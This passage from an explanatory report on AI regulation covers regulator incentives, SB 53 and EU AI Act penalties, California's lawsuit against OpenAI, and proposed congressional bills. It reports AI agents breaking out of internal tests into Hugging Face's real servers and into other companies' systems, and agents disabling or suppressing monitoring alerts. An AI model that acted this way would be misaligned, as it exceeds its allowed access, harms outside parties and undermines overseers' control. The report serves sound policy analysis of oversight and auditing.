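The proposal also discusses the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors. A government could pay private auditors instead, but it would have to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this choice using a model in which companies learn how closely each private regulator checks them and may behave safely only when they would be caught otherwise.

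Rewarding regulators for each violation they catch can discourage them from investing in good tests. Suppose a good test costs a regulator 30, and the government pays 100 for every violation it finds. A company that expects the good test behaves well, so the regulator finds nothing and loses 30, while a lax regulator loses nothing. Regulators then stop investing in good tests, and companies can go back to skimping on safety.

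Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money only if a regulator misses something it should have caught. If the fee is 50 and a test costs 30, a careful regulator keeps 20. A lax one skips the test and keeps all 50 unless the government discovers a violation it missed, so being careful pays better only if the government would discover the violation more than 60% of the time. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. An AI regulator's mistakes are harder to find, particularly if the danger it missed never causes an accident.

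### What the law can punish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they follow the framework. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

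The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, impose fines and restrict a model's sale in the EU.

The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

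| Law | Largest fine for Anthropic | Time to earn it at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act, using 2025 revenue | About $170 million | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act, using 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The two EU figures are rough. The first is based on four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the second assumes that revenue in the last quarter of 2026 will match the third. Because Anthropic has grown so fast, the fine for the same offence could be about nine times as large if the Commission based it on 2026 revenue instead of 2025's.

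A $1 million fine would hardly deter a developer that could save $50 million by skipping safety work, even if the developer were certain to get caught. SB 53 could still matter by forcing companies to report incidents and giving prosecutors a case when a company makes a false statement. The EU's power to keep a model off its market is probably a bigger threat than its fines, since a developer could lose European customers for as long as the restriction lasted.

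These laws have probably affected what companies publish. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or expanded their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. But its reviewers found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks, because a company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to violate. In the law's second month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that SB 53 contributed.

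SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. It requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so talking to METR would not by itself have protected Korbak, even if his account of his dismissal is right. Extending it to reports made to approved evaluators would close this gap, at least for information those evaluators already have permission to see.

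Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The same principle could apply to a developer that lied to investors about its safety testing, if the lie was important enough to affect their decisions. But a company can comply with the law and still sell a product that may be dangerous if it warns investors of the danger, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

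### The lawsuit and the investigations after the Hugging Face break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026. He claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety and security. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

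The remedies sought in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more than an SB 53 fine. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Taking away the profit from carelessness would remove the reason for it, at least where a court finds out about it. The amount would be difficult to work out here because the break-in came from an internal test, not a product that customers had bought.

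The nuisance claim also covers harm to third parties, which customers have little reason to punish. If the claim succeeds, developers will have to take that harm into account.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems, which gives OpenAI's first point some support. But a common problem can still be serious, and the court will have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

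Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that never looked for these problems would have had less to disclose. Courts and lawmakers could reduce the incentive not to look by treating prompt disclosure more leniently, or by requiring every developer to run the same checks. Requiring the checks would be safer, because with leniency alone, companies could still choose not to look.

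The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will test whether it can act on what happens inside a developer before a model's release. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could cover the experiments in which the agents escaped. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the escapes involved Hugging Face's real servers. If the Commission can't act before release, the AI Act will miss some of the dangers that Apollo says final-stage testing misses.

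Neither case has yet shown that these laws make developers safer. A court could reject California's claims, and the Commission hadn't formally opened its investigations by early December. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards before the lawsuit, so embarrassment over the break-in may have prompted the change more than the threat of a penalty did.

### Can anyone audit a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

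Auditors have no agreed way to measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers can use that definition to identify which events to worry about, but not to estimate how likely they are. Two careful auditors could look at the same evidence and reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

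Auditors can still check specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state what they believe about their safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove it. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts by AI agents to get around their limits. An evaluator could secretly stage 200 harmless attempts and count how many the monitoring misses. If it misses 60, it caught only 70% and the claim is false. Nobody has to agree on the odds of a disaster to reach that conclusion. The test works only if the staged attempts resemble the dangerous ones, and a capable model might find a method that nobody thought to stage.

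Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Responsible Care's yearly self-assessments show how easily this can happen. It helps to publish the limits of each audit, as Apollo did in its complaint about OpenAI. But none of the current voluntary arrangements requires a developer to delay a model after a bad result.

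For frontier developers, the delay caused by an audit is a far bigger problem than the expense. Six evaluators each paid $500,000 a year would cost $1 million for four months, the same as the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But a rival that skipped the audit could release its model first. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that advantage, although smaller companies might need simpler audits to stay in the market.

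Three bills in Congress would make such a rule possible. All three would set up a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check the developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, and most of the draft's other measures would take effect after 18 months.
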